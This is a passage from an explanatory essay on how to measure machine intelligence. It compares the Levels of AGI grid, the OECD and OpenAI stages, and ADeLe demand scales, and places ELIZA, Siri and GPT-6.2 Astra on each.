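Human help can raise a score too. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. A program that passed every question to those workers and sent back their answers would seem broadly intelligent, but the intelligence would be theirs.

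A scale made up only of hard tasks can't distinguish weak systems from one another. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ELIZA would have scored within a point of the best model. If the tasks are too easy, the scale can't distinguish strong systems, as has happened with ARC-AGI-1.

### Ordered levels and equal units

A list of levels such as "beginner", "competent" and "expert" is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. The same is true of places in a race, where the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of third place.

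An interval scale has equal steps, so the gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so ten kilograms is twice five kilograms in any unit of weight. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out these distinctions in 1946.

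Saying that one machine is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale. IQ isn't one, because test designers set the average at 100 and work out other scores from people's ranks, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. A percentage score does have a true zero, but its ratios depend on the choice of questions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 40. If the tester adds 100 easy questions that both models get right, the totals become 180 and 140, and the ratio between their scores falls from 2 to about 1.3, even though neither model has changed.

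METR's time horizons have meaningful ratios, since four hours is twice as long as two. A model whose horizon doubles can handle tasks that take a person twice as long, but that doesn't make it twice as intelligent.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine ideas of AGI, including Turing's test, Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's definition, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
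2. Require both breadth and good performance.
3. Require mental tasks but not physical ones. One of Gary Marcus's proposed tests is to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system without a body would fail. The mental tasks should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Laws or ethical worries may keep a capable machine out of a job.
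5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to mark.
6. Describe stages along the way instead of a single finish line. The model here is the standard set of levels for self-driving cars.

The result is a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. Morris and colleagues gave these placements and examples in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
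|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
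| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester would compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a general level, a system must reach it on most mental tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most tasks, including maths and getting facts right, so it counted as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish each model's mix of levels.

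The standard for a Competent AGI is higher than it may sound. If the tasks include specialised work, the system must match a typical accountant at accounting, a typical translator at translation, and so on through most professions, which no single person could do.

Under the grid's rule, a system that reaches the median on most tasks is a Competent AGI even if it performs very poorly on the rest. According to Observer, however, Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away and that such unevenness would have to be eliminated first.

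The levels are ordinal. Competent and Expert are 40 percentile points apart, and Expert and Exceptional are nine apart, but we can't tell which step takes more improvement. The grid also doesn't distinguish between systems that are better than every human. It puts Stockfish and AlphaZero at the same level, although AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of its day in a match.

A rating can also depend on who uses the system. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, although it sometimes drew the wrong number of fingers. They add that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users don't know how to write good prompts.

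The scale's biggest gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate and don't settle which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are required. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people are inconsistent too. They want a benchmark that people keep adding to, and they point out that testers can show that a system hasn't reached a level by finding ordinary tasks that it fails. Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a continuation of this work, and say that progress towards AGI still lacks an empirical basis.

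Aguilera Briones praises the grid for making breadth explicit but sees a problem with who controls it. Google DeepMind wrote the levels, and because there is no set procedure for revising them or choosing the benchmarks, it could change the rules that apply to its own models.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy out of the grid and give it six levels of its own.

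| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3, Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads and people guide it | Using AI to make scientific discoveries |
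| 5, Agent | The AI works on its own | A fully independent personal assistant |

Better systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people decide which level to use. A learner driver may want a car with no automation even after cars can drive themselves. Scoring autonomy and capability on separate scales prevents a common confusion between them. A model that answers only when asked can still be very capable, and nobody would call a thermostat intelligent because it works all winter without supervision.

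Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. Companies have reached neither level, but their agents, such as Manus, already attempt whole freelance projects by themselves.

The grid still doesn't specify how much help a system may have during a test. Its general column puts Mechanical Turk at Level 0 because people do the work. A model that uses software that experts have tuned for the task lies somewhere between Mechanical Turk and a system that works alone, and the grid has no rule for rating it.

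### Generality in degrees

The grid has only two columns, so it classifies every system as either narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays one board game, and a self-driving car, which must steer, read signs and avoid cyclists, both count as narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the two, for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains.

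*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into five degrees, with a zero for systems that can't do anything, and places four systems on this scale.

| Degree | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
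| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human thought | – |
| G.5 | Every mental task that people do | – |

They also rate a system's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its power to affect its surroundings. Waymo's car gets 4 out of 5 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A scale that combined autonomy and generality would hide this difference.

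The five degrees improve on the two columns, especially for narrow systems, but "domain" and "mastery" are still vague. It isn't clear whether medicine is one domain or thirty. The degrees also can't separate ChatGPT-3.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that came out later, because the two cover similar ground. A tester who wanted to measure both depth and breadth could replace the grid's two columns with these degrees, but testers would first have to agree on a list of domains.

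### Stages from OpenAI and the OECD

OpenAI has its own five-stage scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), following a Bloomberg report, lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to PYMNTS, which draws on the same report, reasoners solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents act for a user over several days, and AI at the last stage can do the work of a whole organization. In July 2024, OpenAI put its systems at the first stage and thought they were close to the second.

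OpenAI's stages describe different kinds of ability more than amounts of one ability, so a system need not go through them in order. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which sounds like the fourth stage, but in July 2026 they still failed most of Mazeika and colleagues' freelance projects. The blog post *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's Human Level* objects that OpenAI presented the upper stages as human-level AI when they describe superintelligence. Axios doubts that "human-level problem solving" is any easier to define than AGI.

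The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to build a scale that no AI company controls. More than 50 experts spent five years on it. The scale covers nine human abilities, from language and creativity to vision and handling objects, with five levels each. The top level is full human equivalence, so the scale can't measure anything beyond that. In 2025, the OECD placed current systems at level 2 or 3 on every ability. Its team later acknowledged in *From PISA to AI* that these ratings already needed updating, and planned new ones for early 2026. Expert committees are slow to judge evidence, and AI models change every few months.

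### How ADeLe rates the questions

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five are for areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday life. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it is, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. An unusual question is harder because a model may have memorised a common one. Length matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they need no better grasp of arithmetic.

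Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels from 0 to 5 or more and gives three sample questions per level. One of the paper's examples is a classic test of whether someone can follow another person's beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating this question 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

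They had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the paper's coauthors rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But the coauthors already knew the method, so the check would be worth repeating with people who didn't.

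The ratings show what a benchmark actually tests. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mostly tests whether a model can find the right details in a long patient record. They wanted each benchmark to cover a good range of levels on the abilities it claims to test and to require little of any other ability, but none of the 20 benchmarks did both.

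### Reading an ability from a success curve

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on these questions. The weakest, OpenAI's Babbage-002, got 10 percent right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84 percent. A model's success rate falls as questions demand more of an ability, and they score the model on that ability by the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds its time horizons in much the same way, using the time a task takes a person instead of the demand level.

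Zhou and colleagues measured the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. They kept only the questions where natural science was at least as demanding as anything else on the list, about 3,800 in all, so that a wrong answer probably reflected a lack of science knowledge. They then calculated the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve crossed 50 percent at 4.3, which is therefore Llama's ability in natural science. It gets most level 3 questions right and fewer than half of those at level 5.

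An ability level depends less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama got 62 percent of those science questions right. If a tester added 500 copies of each level 5 question, that figure would fall below 40 percent, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3.

The 18 abilities also help explain confusing results. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3 percent on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems. People cite results like these as proof that language models can or can't reason. The model's ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 on each of three reasoning scales. GSM8K problems typically require 2 or less on these scales and OlymMATH Hard problems about 4 or 5, so one model can easily get both scores.

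Across the 15 models, bigger ones had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering were better at logic. The reasoning models were also better at understanding what other people think, even when they were small. Among Meta's models, the largest was only slightly better than the next largest.

### How much the numbers mean

Zhou and colleagues want their levels to form a ratio scale, so that a level 6 question demands twice as much as a level 3 question. They tie the levels to people with a rule of thumb. If *l* is the level of a question, then the share of people who can answer it is roughly

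$$p = 10^{-(l-1)}.$$

So about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 3 question. If the rule held exactly, one person in 2,000 could answer questions at Llama's level of 4.3, and half of all people could answer a question at level 1.3.

More formally, a question belongs at level 3 if nearly every group of 1,000 people includes someone who can answer it, but groups of 100 often don't. The paper defines the level as the highest number that passes this test, which must be a mistake for "lowest", because a larger group is always more likely to include someone who can answer.

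The steps are equal in the sense that each one makes people who can answer ten times rarer. Ratios between levels are less meaningful because they depend on where the zero is. Romero and colleagues' formula from the opening section, with base 10, moves only the zero, which puts the same level 3 and level 6 questions at levels 2 and 5. The harder question is then two and a half times as demanding, rather than twice as demanding. So even if the rule held, it would support an interval scale but not a ratio scale.

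The rule doesn't always hold, either. It implies that only one person in a thousand could answer a level 4 question, but most five-year-olds know where Sally will look for her marble. Zhou and colleagues admit that nobody has yet calibrated the scales properly against people. Until somebody does, a 4 for logic and a 4 for understanding other minds may not be equally impressive.

### Predicting answers to new questions

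If the levels describe something real, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small prediction program on each question's 18 demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

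ADeLe's average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. Two rival programs that worked from the wording of the questions scored 0.79 and 0.74 on the unseen tasks, and both trailed ADeLe by more on the unseen benchmarks. ADeLe's predicted chances of success differed from the real success rates by about four percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks.

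This is good evidence that the levels capture something that carries over from one test to another. But a score of 0.75 means the program puts a pair in the wrong order a quarter of the time, which is too often to rely on it for a single important question. The program also needs the model's results on thousands of other questions before it can predict anything.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the method, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks. That figure is probably GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on the paired comparison, which was the highest of any model and came from familiar tasks. The score isn't the share of predictions that were right.

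### Which scale to use

ADeLe distinguishes more finely among weak language models. It scores Babbage-002 and GPT-3.5 separately on each of 18 abilities, while the grid would rate both Emerging at best. The grid is better for simple programs that do one thing. It puts calculator software and Deep Blue four levels apart, while ADeLe would score both at about zero on every ability because they can't process its questions.

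Neither works well for the strongest systems. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but the current set has very few questions above level 5, and the best models were already answering many level 5 questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to estimate some abilities by extending the curve past the data. To ensure that every curve eventually falls, they added an imaginary result of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. The strongest model they tested dates from December 2024, and much better ones have come out since.

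The plan is to add harder questions. Old scores should barely change, because a weak model would fail the new questions anyway. The comparison with people would still stop working near level 11, where, by the rule of thumb, fewer than one person in the world could answer. The grid has plenty of room above today's general systems, but its levels are so wide that a model could improve a lot without moving up.

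ADeLe is much easier for an outsider to apply than Google DeepMind's grid. Its rubrics, questions and code are public, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* invites people to try them on other models and add new scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has used the rubrics to predict when a model is likely to fail. Anyone who can pay to run a model on 16,108 questions can work out its abilities and compare the results with someone else's. Anyone can place a system on the grid in a few minutes, but two people who disagree about its level have no agreed test to settle it.

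ADeLe achieves this by leaving out much of what strong AI has to do. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long answers or have several good solutions, because machines can't mark them reliably. The test is also text-only, so it doesn't cover seeing, hearing or acting in the world. A model could do very well on all 18 scales without showing that it could run a small business for a week. The grid allows for such open-ended work, but only as a task that a future test ought to include.

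## Placing ELIZA, Siri and later systems on the scales

Anyone who has used ELIZA, Siri and GPT-6.2 Astra would rank them in that order, from weakest to strongest, and a good scale should do the same. Most of the measures described so far rank Astra highest, but their rankings of the other two differ, and several can't distinguish ELIZA from a pocket calculator. This is partly because of how ELIZA and Siri process sentences.

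### How ELIZA works

ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) replies to typed sentences using a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. It looks up each word the user types, picks the most important keyword it finds and applies that keyword's rules. One rule takes the sentence apart, and another builds a reply from some of the pieces.

If someone types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA applies a rule for "you" that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then drops the first piece and puts the third between "What makes you think I" and "you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA would handle "It seems that you photocopy me" in the same way, because neither rule depends on what the third piece means.

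ELIZA's keywords are ranked. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and a reply based on "I" would be something dull like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so ELIZA asks "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum deserves the credit for this shrewd question, just as Chollet credits the intelligence of programs in general to the people who wrote them.

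If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a generic remark or uses a reply it saved earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The question looks insightful, but ELIZA used a saved reply because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

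The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords. ELIZA's script is separate from its program, so anyone could write a new one, and scripts already existed in Welsh and German.

Few people have used Weizenbaum's original ELIZA. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, wrote a copy in the language Lisp from the published description, and it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a version in BASIC that hobbyists typed into their home computers. The original code turned up among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on a simulated IBM computer of the period, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). It reproduced the 1966 conversation except for two replies, but it crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

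They also found a teaching mode that Weizenbaum had mentioned in only one sentence. A user can type a plus sign, add or change rules during a conversation, and save the new script to disk. Even a score for ELIZA should therefore state which version was tested, since some copies may lack this mode and others don't crash on numbers.

### The ELIZA effect

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he or she has never heard of boats. People credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, but, as Weizenbaum put it, "these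 are the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

This habit became known as the ELIZA effect. Users wanted privacy to confide in the program, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. In a well-known story, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read the records of everyone's conversations, and she was outraged.

Weizenbaum opened his paper by hoping that readers who saw how ELIZA worked would think "I could have written that" and regard it as a curiosity. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, goes further and argues that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA as a chatbot. On this account, he set out to study how people come to mistake a program for an intelligent one, and ELIZA accidentally became the most famous example of that mistake.

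The effect matters for measurement because a human judge who scores a conversation also scores whatever they read into it. Morris and colleagues cite Weizenbaum's paper when they object that the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. A tester can reduce the effect by asking for something a vague reply can't satisfy, such as a sum or a phone number from yesterday.

### Siri in 2011 and in 2026

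Siri came to the iPhone in October 2011, the year after Apple bought the start-up that made it. Apple's servers turned the user's speech into text, and the software then worked out which of a fixed set of jobs the user wanted, such as setting an alarm, sending a message or checking the weather. Each job was like a form with blanks to fill in. For "Remind me to call my mother at six", the job is a reminder and the blanks are what to do and when. If the user left out the time, Siri asked for it. Siri then passed the completed form to an app or outside service to carry out. It sent many factual questions to Wolfram Alpha, a question-answering service, and offered a web search when nothing else fitted the request.

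As with ELIZA, people had to prepare this Siri for each kind of request in advance. But a match in ELIZA only produces a sentence, while a match in Siri could trigger an action, such as setting an alarm for six o'clock. Apple extended the list of jobs over the years, and in September 2016 it let other companies' apps handle a few kinds of request, such as booking a ride. The Siri of late 2016 was therefore a different system from the Siri of early 2016.

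Apple (2026) announced a complete replacement, Siri AI, in June. Siri AI uses large models, some running on the device and some on Apple's servers, instead of matching requests to a list. According to TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026), Apple built it with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. A component that Apple calls the orchestrator connects the models to an index of the device's contents and to a set of actions inside apps.

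MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" among the requests Siri AI can handle. Siri's 2011 design would have needed a job called something like "find a door code in a message". Siri AI can search the user's messages, identify the one with the code and answer. It can also move a meeting to Thursday, describe what is on the screen, draft an email, answer questions about a photo and continue an old conversation on another device.

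The name "Siri" therefore covers systems as different as a timer and a chatbot, so a score for it needs a version and a date. It may also need a place and a device, because two people who ask Siri the same question on the same day could be testing different systems. Apple released the new software in September 2026 and added languages to Siri AI in October, but the only iPhones that can run it are the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and newer models. Apple said in June that iPhones in the European Union, and all its devices in China, wouldn't get Siri AI at first.

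### An IQ of 23.94

Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, gave Siri an IQ. They wanted one model for people and machines, and settled on four abilities: taking information in (*I*), giving it out (*O*), storing and mastering it (*S*), and creating something new from it (*C*). The IQ is a weighted average,

$$Q = a\,f(I) + b\,f(O) + c\,f(S) + d\,f(C), \qquad a + b + c + d = 100\%,$$

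where each *f* is a score for one ability and *a* to *d* are the weights. They divided the four abilities into 15 sub-tests, wrote question banks, and in 2014 tested 50 search engines and people of three ages. In 2016 they tested newer systems, including Siri.

| Test-taker | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 18-year-olds | 97 | – |
| 12-year-olds | 84.5 | – |
| 6-year-olds | 55.5 | – |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
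| Duer, Baidu's assistant | – | 37.2 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 |
| Bing | – | 31.98 |
| Xiaobing, Microsoft's chatbot | – | 24.48 |
| Siri | – | 23.94 |

Siri came last of the seven systems in the 2016 ranking, with about half of Google's score and less than half of a six-year-old's. These scores aren't ordinary IQs, which compare people with others of their own age, so that an average six-year-old gets 100. They look more like marks out of 100, so "Siri has an IQ of 24" is misleading. The comparison with children also uses human scores from 2014 and a Siri score from 2016.

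The weights are the biggest weakness. Liu and colleagues don't give their values or explain how they chose them, and the ranking can depend on them. For example, a search engine might score 40 for input, 40 for output, 80 for storage and 0 for creation, while a voice assistant scores 80, 80, 20 and 0. With equal weights, the assistant wins by 45 to 40. If storage counts for 40 percent and the others for 20 percent each, the search engine wins by 48 to 40. The paper also doesn't list the 15 sub-tests, so readers can't tell from it which questions Siri got wrong or whether its half-point gap behind Xiaobing is meaningful.

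Counting input and output as half of intelligence is also odd. Liu and colleagues test input by checking whether the system can take in knowledge through sound, pictures or text. A company could raise the input score by adding a camera, and a person who can't hear would presumably lose marks.

### Grades from stones to gods

Liu and colleagues also sort every system into one of seven grades.

| Grade | What puts a system there | Their examples |
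|---|---|---|
| 0 | Combinations they think don't exist, such as input without output | None |
| 1 | It exchanges no information with people | Stones, water drops |
| 2 | It exchanges information, but its knowledge never grows | Smart washing machines |
| 3 | Its knowledge can grow through upgrades | Home computers, AlphaGo |
| 4 | It can also share knowledge over a network | Google Brain, websites |
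| 5 | It can also create new knowledge | People |
| 6 | All four abilities approach infinity | A god |

The grades mostly describe how engineers have built and connected a system, not how well it performs. AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, gets grade 3 because Google hadn't let it play online, while an ordinary website gets grade 4. Connecting AlphaGo to the internet would have raised its grade without improving its play. Liu and colleagues didn't grade Siri, but it ran on servers that Apple could update for everyone at once, so it would presumably have received grade 4 too, despite its IQ of 23.94.

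They thought AlphaGo might have deserved credit for creativity if it had learned by generating its own games without human help. Later in 2017, Google DeepMind published AlphaZero, which did almost exactly that. It would have come close to grade 5, alongside people, even though it played only three board games, because no grade depends on how many different things a system can do.

Liu and colleagues write the grade as a function of the IQ, which can't be right. The IQ is a weighted average, so a system with a large store of knowledge and no creativity can have the same IQ as one with less knowledge and some creativity, even though the two belong to different grades. The scheme is also out of date. Liu and colleagues put a system that creates new things from a fixed store of knowledge at grade 0, because they thought none existed. A language model that can write an original proof, but whose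 parameters stay the same after release, fits that description fairly well unless its maker's updates count as growth.

### The AGI score, item by item

Hendrycks and colleagues' rubric for the AGI score is detailed enough to apply to older systems. The figures in the next table are estimates. The lower number is from a strict grader who counts only what the system does without help from other software, and the higher is from a lenient grader who counts everything the product does. The table leaves out the item on made-up answers, which needs separate treatment.

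| Item and its points | Pocket calculator | ELIZA, original code | Siri, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with numbers of up to five digits (1) | 0–1 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Doing simple sums as fast as an adult (1) | 0–1 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Current affairs, with search allowed (1) | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Recalling a set of words two days later (1) | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Recalling a short text or phone number two days later (1) | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
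| Transcribing clear speech as well as a person (2) | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Everything else (89) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0–2** | **0–1** | **0–7** |

Siri's speech score is the least certain. The rubric requires a word error rate below 5.83 percent on a standard set of recorded audiobooks, and without a 2016 result for Siri on those recordings, the two points are a guess. On current affairs, Siri could say who the president was but would have struggled to judge whether the economy had been in recession for the past year.

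ELIZA might earn its point through its teaching mode. A user could add a rule that answers the word "groceries" with twenty items, save the script and load it two days later. ELIZA would then recite the list perfectly. It couldn't do this with a phone number, because it treats a number in a reply rule as an instruction to insert part of the user's sentence.

The omitted item awards four points for not making up answers, which requires a "hallucination rate" below 5 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ELIZA never answers a factual question, so it would never get one wrong, and a literal grader would have to give it four points that GPT-5 failed to earn. A sensible grader would give it nothing, because the item is about the accuracy of the knowledge a system retrieves, and Hendrycks and colleagues mostly treat such tests as necessary but not sufficient. Since a system can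 meet the threshold by not answering, a tester should also report the share of correct answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC results suggest a total of about 60. A lenient grader might add nearly all of the ten points for long-term storage if Astra kept notes in a file and reread them, bringing the total to about 70.

Astra has probably also gained some of the other 30 points that GPT-5 missed, so 60 to 70 is a cautious estimate. But it could lose points on the speed items. The rubric counts thinking time, so a model that reasons for half a minute before dividing 72 by 2 would lose a point that GPT-5 earned. A tester should therefore use one reasoning setting throughout, instead of taking the puzzle scores from a slow setting and the speed scores from a fast one.

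### Learning, conversation and levels

The calculator, ELIZA and the Siri of 2016 would all score about zero on Legg and Veness's AIQ, the runnable approximation to universal intelligence, because they can't change what they do to get more reward. AIQ runs each test program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that ignores rewards loses in one run what it gained in the other, apart from chance. A few lines of code that track which action has earned the most reward would score higher than all three systems, even though Siri could take dictation.

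Astra could learn from rewards and would score above zero, but testing it properly would be expensive. A test as long as Legg and Veness's would take a billion turns and cost ten million dollars at a cent per turn.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness and 100 percent with its maker's settings. ELIZA and the old Siri would score zero because they can't play the games. Chollet's formula correctly gives ELIZA's teaching mode a score of zero. ELIZA looks like a quick learner in this mode because it acquires a new reply from a single example, but the rule the teacher types in is the whole solution, so the generalisation difficulty is zero.

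Of these systems, only ELIZA has Turing test results. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators judged it human in 17 to 23 percent of games, depending on the design. Siri would probably have done worse, because it was built to finish tasks quickly, and answering a question about its weekend with a web search wouldn't fool many interrogators. The nearest evidence for Astra comes from GPT-5, which won 59 percent of 15-minute games when told to imitate a slangy young person. Astra would probably win more than half with the same instructions.

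Morris and colleagues rate Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as Competent narrow systems, meaning that the systems perform at least as well as the median skilled adult. The paper doesn't name the task, and it is hard to identify a comparison group of skilled adults for a task like setting a timer. The rating dates from 2023, but a 2016 rating would hardly differ. The paper doesn't list ELIZA, which resembles the simple rule-based systems that it rates as Emerging, one level lower.

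Astra belongs in the general column, at Competent if it matches the typical skilled adult at most mental tasks and at Emerging if it doesn't. The best result on freelance work so far, 16.1 percent for a different model in July, suggests that this is still in doubt. Siri AI also belongs in the general column because it uses the same kind of language model, so a software update moved Siri from narrow to general.

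The table puts these results side by side. An asterisk marks an estimate.

| Measure | Pocket calculator | ELIZA | Siri, 2016 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, as AIQ | About 0* | About 0* | About 0* | Above 0* |
| Skill acquisition, as ARC-AGI-3 | 0%* | 0%* | 0%* | 70.3% or 100%, depending on harness |
| AGI score | 0–2%* | 0–1%* | 0–7%* | 60–70%* |
| Turing test, games judged human | Can't take part | 17–23% | Below ELIZA* | Above 50%* |
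| Levels of AGI | 0, No AI | 1, Emerging narrow* | 2, Competent narrow | 1 or 2, general* |

### Where the order breaks down

The Turing test is the only measure here that puts ELIZA above Siri, and it has also put ELIZA above a language model. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 by 22 percent to 20. GPT-3.5 could write an essay on almost any subject, while ELIZA had a short list of keywords, so a measure of general ability should put GPT-3.5 far ahead.

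The likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 sounded like a helpful assistant, which is what people expect a machine to sound like, and ELIZA didn't.

On one item, the AGI score can also place an older system above a newer one. One of its memory examples is "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?", which the tester must ask in a new session so that the system can't look back through the conversation. GPT-5 got zero for the whole area of long-term storage. In 2011, Siri could add milk to a list in the Reminders app and read the list back a week later, though a paper notebook can also keep a list that long. If the Reminders app counts as part of Siri, the 2011 Siri beats GPT-5 on this item.

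Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the rubric bans external tools in the memory tests, and that Siri stored the list without learning anything. This repeats their objection to workarounds, but the ban is hard to apply to a product. The rules give internet search as an example of a tool, but not the user's own reminders. Siri AI will make the problem worse because it can answer "What was that movie my brother told me to watch last week?" by searching the user's messages, which an outside observer would find hard to distinguish from remembering.

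A fair tester applies the same rule to every system. If Siri may use its lists, GPT-5 should be allowed to save notes and read them the next day, and it might then score several points instead of zero. If neither system may use stored information, both score zero. Siri outscores GPT-5 only when the grader judges Siri as a product and GPT-5 as a bare model.

The calculator and ELIZA cause a different problem, because both are at the bottom of nearly every scale. They tie on AIQ and ARC-AGI-3. On the AGI score, a strict grader gives both zero and a lenient one puts the calculator one point ahead. The calculator can't enter a Turing test. Levels of AGI puts ELIZA higher, but only because Morris and colleagues class calculators as "No AI". A calculator multiplies better than any person, so on performance alone it would be a Superhuman narrow system, four levels above ELIZA. Classing it as "No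 AI" is an exception to the paper's first principle, which is to judge a system by what it can do and not how it does it.

A test with easier questions could give both ELIZA and a calculator scores above zero. Liu and colleagues' test, whatever its faults, separated Siri from Google by more than 23 points because its questions were easy enough for a six-year-old to answer more than half of them. But the order of ELIZA and the calculator would then depend on how many of the questions were sums and how many were conversation. People would also rank the two differently depending on whether they wanted help with arithmetic or company.

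## Checking that a score can be trusted

The calculator and ELIZA tie on several scales because of the questions those scales contain. Other faults are harder to spot because they don't show in the score. Testers can look for them with a few checks, and each check has found faults in well-known tests.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or answers. The clearest sign is that the system produces something it couldn't have worked out from the question.

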